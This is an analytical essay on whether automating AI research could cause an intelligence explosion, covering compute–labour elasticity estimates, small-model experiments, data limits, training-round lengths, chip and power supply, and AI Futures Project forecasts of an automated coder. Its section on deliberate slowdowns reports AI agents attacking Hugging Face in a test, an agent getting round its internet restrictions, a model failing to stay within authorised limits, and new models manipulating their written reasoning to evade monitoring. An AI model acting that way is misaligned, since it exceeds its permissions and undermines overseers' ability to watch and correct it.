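Suppose a company has ten ideas for a better training method. It could test all ten on large models, or its researchers could think harder and test only the best two. If thinking can replace testing, labour and compute are *substitutes*, and a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If every idea needs its own large test, labour and compute are *complements*, and the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips to run their tests.

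The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means the two inputs are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry.

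Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. The paper's main estimate is an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

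The second calculation gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and compute perfect complements, so a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The first calculation counts compute itself as an input, while the second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The largest models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if nothing else could replace them. Which calculation is right depends on whether a useful experiment has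 to grow along with the largest model.

One result favors the second calculation. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the first calculation should have left the elasticity unchanged, but the elasticity fell sharply. The data are too weak to settle the question, though. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, every company in their data could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year.

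Other figures are very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as training. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect either elasticity if it were the same factor every year, but a change in the ratio between 2014 and 2024 could make both wrong.

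Even if labour and compute are complements, it matters a lot how strong the effect is. Suppose an unlimited number of excellent AI researchers arrived tomorrow and the company's compute stayed the same. If $\sigma$ is the elasticity, $w$ is the weight of compute in research (between 0 and 1) and progress is proportional to research effort, the pace of progress could rise at most by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{w}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

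| Elasticity | Limit if compute has half the weight | Limit if compute has two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.25 between code and human effort in software production. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of an elasticity of 0.83, which would limit progress to about 30 times today's pace. A year of progress would then take 12 days. So a shortage of compute can rule out endless acceleration and still allow a very large jump, although the pace would fall again as new ideas got harder to find.

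Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the main training runs in the same proportion. If a company uses the saved compute to train a bigger model, its next round of near-frontier experiments gets bigger too, and it can run no more of them than before. It could avoid this by holding its largest model at the same level of ability for a while, but a rival might use the time to overtake it.

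We could learn more from an experiment than from another analysis of old spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test whether methods that work in small models carry over to large ones. For example, half of the teams might get a hundredth as much compute as the others. If the low-compute teams' best ideas worked just as well in the largest models, labour would have replaced most of the compute. If they failed, Whitfill and Wu's second calculation would look right. But testing ideas in the largest models requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

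### What small models can show

Results from small models have misled researchers before. In 2020 an influential study concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data. In 2022 another study found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then, companies had trained several large models on too little text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers traced the contradiction to choices of method that distort the results of small models most.

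Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, are more optimistic. They argue that experiments on small models gave unreliable results because researchers hadn't tuned the models properly. Before training a model, a developer has to choose settings such as how strongly it adjusts after each mistake. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no regular relation between size and performance, but with 256 they could accurately predict the performance of larger models. Larger models were also easier to tune. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million *parameters* (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) to 28.1% for models with 134 million.

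This kind of search takes little compute. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, so training 256 of them takes less than 256 chip-hours. The work is also tedious and automatically scored, and agents do that kind of work well.

But the largest model in the study had 268 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had about 650 times as many. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate, and they recommend using small models to understand how a design behaves rather than to predict exact results. They demonstrated their method by testing where in the network to rescale the signals. They got the right answer, but they already knew what it should be because the field had spent years settling the question. They also expect research on training data to need different techniques.

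If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest model, the company gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. But according to Whitfill and Wu, this one-off gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the small runs still have to grow in step with the large ones. To avoid that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from relatively smaller runs, first a thousandth the size of the largest model, then a millionth, and so on. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

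### Data and feedback

A shortage of training data could also hold the loop back. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate good work for models to imitate, but the experts may have little left to demonstrate once the models outperform them.

Companies have got round this in programming and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which works there because a computer can check the model's attempts. AI research suits this method fairly well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, an agent with one machine could test several hundred changes in a day.

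Feedback is much slower in biology than in AI development. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but someone has to grow the cells, wait for the result and repeat the test because living things vary. A trial in patients takes years. AI companies also have to wait for some feedback, such as whether customers still like a new model after using it for a month.

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data would slow the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work arguing that most past improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data, in which case data needn't become a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to have come from better data. Existing studies can't separate the effects of better algorithms and better data, because they compare published models that differ in both.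 Researchers could train models using old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, and see which change helped more.

AI can also write problems to train itself on, but the answers need a reliable check. If the only check is another model that makes the same mistakes, more data will reinforce those mistakes. The loop could therefore run quickly on work that a computer can check and slowly on everything else.

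### How long each round takes

A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. However fast the AI researchers work, they can't use the next model until its training is finished.

Toby Ord works out the consequences of accelerating progress in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the standard equation, acceleration sends software quality towards a *vertical asymptote*, a date at which it would become infinite. The equation treats progress as continuous, but a real loop runs in rounds, with each model helping to build the next. Each round brings a finite improvement, so software quality could become infinite by that date only if infinitely many rounds took place before then.

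That is possible only if the rounds get shorter very quickly. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into twelve months:

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12.$$

If the rounds instead take 6 months, then 6/2, 6/3, 6/4 and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total time to stay finite. The first 10 rounds take about 18 months, and the first 100 take 31 months. If no round can take less than three months, the company gets at most four a year and there is no asymptote, however large each improvement is.

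In the accelerating case that Chan and colleagues calculated, training time could soon hold the loop back. The ninth doubling of software quality takes half a month. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, the company would need six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, from a single run to keep up.

A company can shorten the wait for better models by improving a finished model with further training or better tools, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithmic improvements could keep speeding up experiments and training runs, so that progress continues to accelerate. So far, though, companies have used much of the extra efficiency to train better models rather than to finish sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that frontier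 training runs will keep getting longer until around 2027.

Ord thinks each part of the loop has a minimum duration. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but instructions are only a small part of what makes a model good, so the gains would soon run out. A better way of training a large model takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while each round of the loop got shorter, then settle into a fast but steady growth rate, and finally level off.

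Growth would still be fast. Suppose every round takes three months, the first doubles software quality, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16. After nine months the software is 128 times better, though its quality would still be finite at any later date. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord's argument is therefore a serious objection to an explosion as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term, where capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. It is a much weaker objection to the kind that worries Chan and colleagues, where years of progress happen in months.

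### Chips, power and money

Past software progress has coincided with rapid growth in compute, so it might slow if the supply of chips grew more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and warns that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could eventually limit it.

Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to make about $725 billion of capital investments in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If that growth continued, they would spend about $2.3 trillion in 2028. Investors would presumably finance that only if they expected AI revenue to grow about as fast. In September, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Utilities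 can't quickly supply power to many more data centres of that size.

There was no sign of a stall by the summer. Fortune reported that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to late July, more than double that of a year earlier. These limits are more likely to matter in 2028 than in 2027, because companies have already ordered much of what they will install next year.

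### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026 the companies also began to hold themselves back. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after similar incidents.

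A longer pause may have followed. After an agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced in late September that it was pausing other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. But in November OpenAI described how its researchers had developed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause didn't stop it from producing new models.

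OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects safety to become a regular limit on speed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes him as predicting that progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". One of the main ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes while it works, but the newest models can manipulate that text and can do some complicated tasks without writing any. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies agree on shared safety standards. But he also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI, an argument that Kahn calls circular.

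On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators only let outsiders observe the pace, whereas coordination would slow it but requires companies to trust that their rivals are slowing down too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Later that month, Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and deals with internal controls and auditors.

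Competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up in the year to October. A slowdown of a few weeks could have happened while hardly showing in the yearly average, but the finding gives no sign of a lasting one.

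Deliberate slowing makes forecasts harder to judge. Many forecasts are about how soon AI *could* do something if the companies went as fast as technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster says on this basis that AI will be able to run a whole research project by the end of 2028, but the companies spend nine months on pauses and it happens in September 2029. She missed the date even though she judged the technology correctly. Her forecast would have been easier to grade if she had given one date for full speed and another that allowed for pauses.

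The same reasoning could give companies an excuse for missed predictions. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. If it doesn't, the company could blame its own caution, and it would be partly right. But a pause of several weeks in some of its training can't explain a delay of more than a few months. Slower work under stricter security rules could explain more, but outsiders would find that slowdown much harder to measure than an announced pause.

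## How much would automating AI research shorten the wait for every other computer job?

Frontier companies employ only thousands of researchers, so automating their work would directly affect very few of the people who work at a computer. The argument that it could affect everyone else indirectly is that AI will take over AI R&D before most other work, and that faster research will then produce systems that can do the remaining jobs, including our bookkeeper's. If so, her job could become automatable soon after the researchers' jobs do, even if AI is still bad at bookkeeping when it takes over research.

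### Would AI research come first?

Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before other computer jobs. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's. To train a model on bookkeeping, a company may have to persuade accountancy firms to share their clients' records, but it already owns the records of its researchers' experiments.

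Progress in coding supports this view. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from over 80% in May. But people still set the direction of research and decide whether to release a model. The report also claims that frontier companies expect to hand over all of AI R&D between 2027 and 2028. This overstates its sources, which are a forecast to which Clark gave a 60% chance and an OpenAI document that sets March 2028 as a target.

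It is less clear that AI will master the rest of research before ordinary office work. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were bad at judging which ideas to pursue. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cites preliminary results in which the newer Opus 5 matched human experts at this, but only on tasks with checkable answers. If judgement remains a weakness, AI could take over many office jobs before it takes over research. Automated research would then come too late to speed up the automation of those jobs.

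### Forecasting the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, built a model of the whole sequence. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI then gets better at choosing research projects, until it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The nonprofit calls this "top-expert-dominating AI".

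OpenAI's research staff would give up 40% of their team to keep their coding agents. At the automated coder milestone, a company would give up all of its software engineers to keep its coding agents.

The project prefers to forecast this date from *coding uplift*, which is how many times more coding engineers get done with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the project measures AI's contribution as uplift minus 1 and assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift at the milestone at 20. The wait is then

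$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which gives May 2028. Other values that Kokotajlo and his colleagues discuss give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

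The last row uses roughly the gain that METR measured for new participants in its second trial, which Kokotajlo regards as a lower bound. The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. That implies a doubling time of 2 months, or 3.5 after correcting for an unusually strong model. But the first survey covered 30 especially heavy users of Claude Code, so the two surveys covered different groups. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

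If we put Anthropic's October estimate of 12 into the formula, the automated coder is only four months away, which is a good reason to distrust either the estimate or the formula.

Uplift also doesn't measure what AI could produce without people. At an uplift of 20, a company that stopped using AI would keep 5% of its output, so it would rather lose its engineers than its AI if AI alone could produce more than 5%. But if one essential step still needed a person, AI alone would produce nothing, and the company would rather keep its engineers however high the uplift was. A reader raised much the same objection in a comment on the project's August post.

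The project makes two other forecasts of the date, one from METR's time horizon and one from AI companies' revenue. Neither is obviously better. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project found that revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it has to guess how much the leading company would be earning at the milestone.

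All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. I'd give it less weight, because the same few people chose the inputs by judgement. They tried to choose them before seeing the results, but Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own values.

### From coding to everything else

In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Halstead, publishing his own for the first time, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered these because he thought it was too confident.

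The project has since come to expect faster progress. Its November update, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An explosion in 2027 would come before the dates the project forecast in August for the automated coder, so at least some of its forecasts have probably moved earlier by several months or more.

The gap between an automated coder and AI that can do everything else matters most for the bookkeeper. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median for top-expert AI was about January 2035, three years after his median for the automated coder. Both dates then moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap stayed at roughly three years. Top-expert AI would be much more capable than ordinary bookkeeping requires, so on Lifland's dates, AI should be able to do ordinary computer jobs by mid-2033 at the latest, and possibly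 well before then.

These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect the gap to be shorter than the model predicts, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research. But the project recently lengthened the model's gap by including the time needed to train each new AI system. Halstead gives a 25% chance that other delays would keep the gap at six months or longer.

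### How AI 2027 has held up

Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario that he, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI reaches roughly the automated coder level at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. The project estimates that real progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the 21 months become 28, and the automated coder would arrive in August 2027. At 60%, which Kokotajlo also considers, it would arrive in early 2028.

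The scenario's predictions have varied widely in accuracy, which a single percentage doesn't show. Its section on early 2026 predicted the automation of coding, which was about right. Its section on mid-2026 predicted that China would merge its AI efforts under state direction, but the project has seen no sign of this. AI's uplift to research also lags well behind the other measures, partly because the project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This shortfall matters because that uplift would bring the later milestones forward.

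The AI 2027 scenario did not match everyone's best guess. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that its overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AGI was around 2031 at publication and had moved to 2035 by November 2025, before later moving back. If the automated coder is late, that counts more against Kokotajlo's original forecast than against Lifland's.

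### Better at research but not at bookkeeping

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes *narrow* abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The paper's condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating on its own depends only on the narrow abilities. AI could therefore improve its own algorithms faster and faster while barely getting better at bookkeeping.

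For broad abilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms have to keep helping with ordinary work. Suppose an AI gets 5% of coding steps and 5% of bookkeeping steps wrong. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency halves its coding errors. The first gain cuts its bookkeeping errors by 40%, the second by 20% and the third by only 10%, because it is running out of records to learn from. After all three gains, the software is 1,000 times as efficient. The AI now completes 20 coding steps without a mistake 88% of the time, but it completes the bookkeeper's 20 steps without a mistake only

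$$(1 - 0.0216)^{20} \approx 65\%$$

of the time. Both figures started at 36%. Faster research would get her AI to 65% sooner, but it wouldn't get it much further.

I made these numbers up, but there are good reasons improvement could slow like this. Feedback is slower or more expensive in many other fields than in AI research, and some of what the bookkeeper knows, such as which supplier sends duplicate invoices, may not be recorded anywhere. Her firm may also refuse to let an AI company see its clients' accounts. Lifland thinks including data shortages in the model would probably lengthen his timelines only a bit.

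Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further and argue that broad automation matters more than automated research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland with Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is several decades away. One defense of their view is that research is itself a broad job. A researcher has to notice odd results, persuade colleagues and decide when to give up, so an AI that could replace her completely could already do most office jobs. The gap between automating research and automating other computer work would then be small, but only because automated research would arrive late.

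The best reply is that faster research could find ways round the shortage of data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an AI that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such a system could learn about the duplicate invoice from being told once, as a new employee would. AI could also help build better training environments, perhaps a simulated accountancy firm with a messy shared folder and difficult suppliers. Two of the paper's economists, writing for METR, also say that the evidence for each possible obstacle isn't overwhelming.

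This reply depends on a discovery nobody has made yet. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes acceleration as more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. Recent evidence fits that, since METR measured Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up mostly on tasks that are easy to check. We could test whether messier work has sped up too by comparing scores from before and after October 2025. The Remote Labor Index can't provide that comparison because its first results date from that month.

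### The chance of six years of progress in two

The August 2025 forecasts of a threefold speed-up come from a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

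The participants also said how their answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is therefore misleading when it says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in this case.

If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's beliefs, she can't have given AI more than a

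$$\frac{0.08}{0.18} \approx 44\%$$

chance of reaching that level, or her overall estimate would have been above 8%. The experts' answers are harder to explain. Either they were nearly certain that AI would pass the test anyway, or they thought that passing it would make little difference. Evidence that AI can do month-long research should therefore persuade the superforecasters much more than the experts.

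The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, but the superforecasters were split. The study's questions about effects on society were mostly about extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, so we can learn little from them about office jobs. METR calls the results suggestive because there were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

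### If the job is four years away

Suppose that at today's pace it would take four more years to develop an AI that could do the bookkeeper's whole job. If research becomes $s$ times as fast after $d$ years, and research is all that is missing, the wait is

$$d + \frac{4-d}{s} \text{ years}.$$

If AI progress continues at its current pace, the wait is four years, from December 2026 to December 2030. If progress becomes twice as fast in December 2026 and stays that fast, the wait ends in December 2028. If it doubles in speed two years later, half of the progress has already happened at the old pace and the other half takes one year, so the wait ends in December 2029.

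The last column of the table covers the case where faster research speeds up only half of the progress. The other half, which might be collecting records from accountancy firms, continues at today's speed and can't happen at the same time as the research.

| Change in the speed of research | Wait if research is all that is missing | Wait if half is other work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 4 years |
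| Twofold, starting in two years | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| Twofold, starting now | 2 years | 3 years |
| Tenfold, starting in two years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |

A forecaster can easily count the same speed-up twice. If she reached her estimate of four years by extending the past year's trend, it already includes whatever speed-up AI has produced so far. At Anthropic, doubling the pace again would mean improving models almost four times as fast as before October 2025.

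A speed-up also takes more years off a long wait than off a short one. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050. If that expert assumed progress would continue at today's pace, doubling that pace from now on would bring the date forward to about 2038. The same doubling would bring a 2028 forecast forward by only about a year.

If work other than research takes up half the wait, the bookkeeper would still have three years before her job is automated, even if research became infinitely fast in two years. An AI company could get the same result by collecting bookkeeping records twice as fast, starting today.
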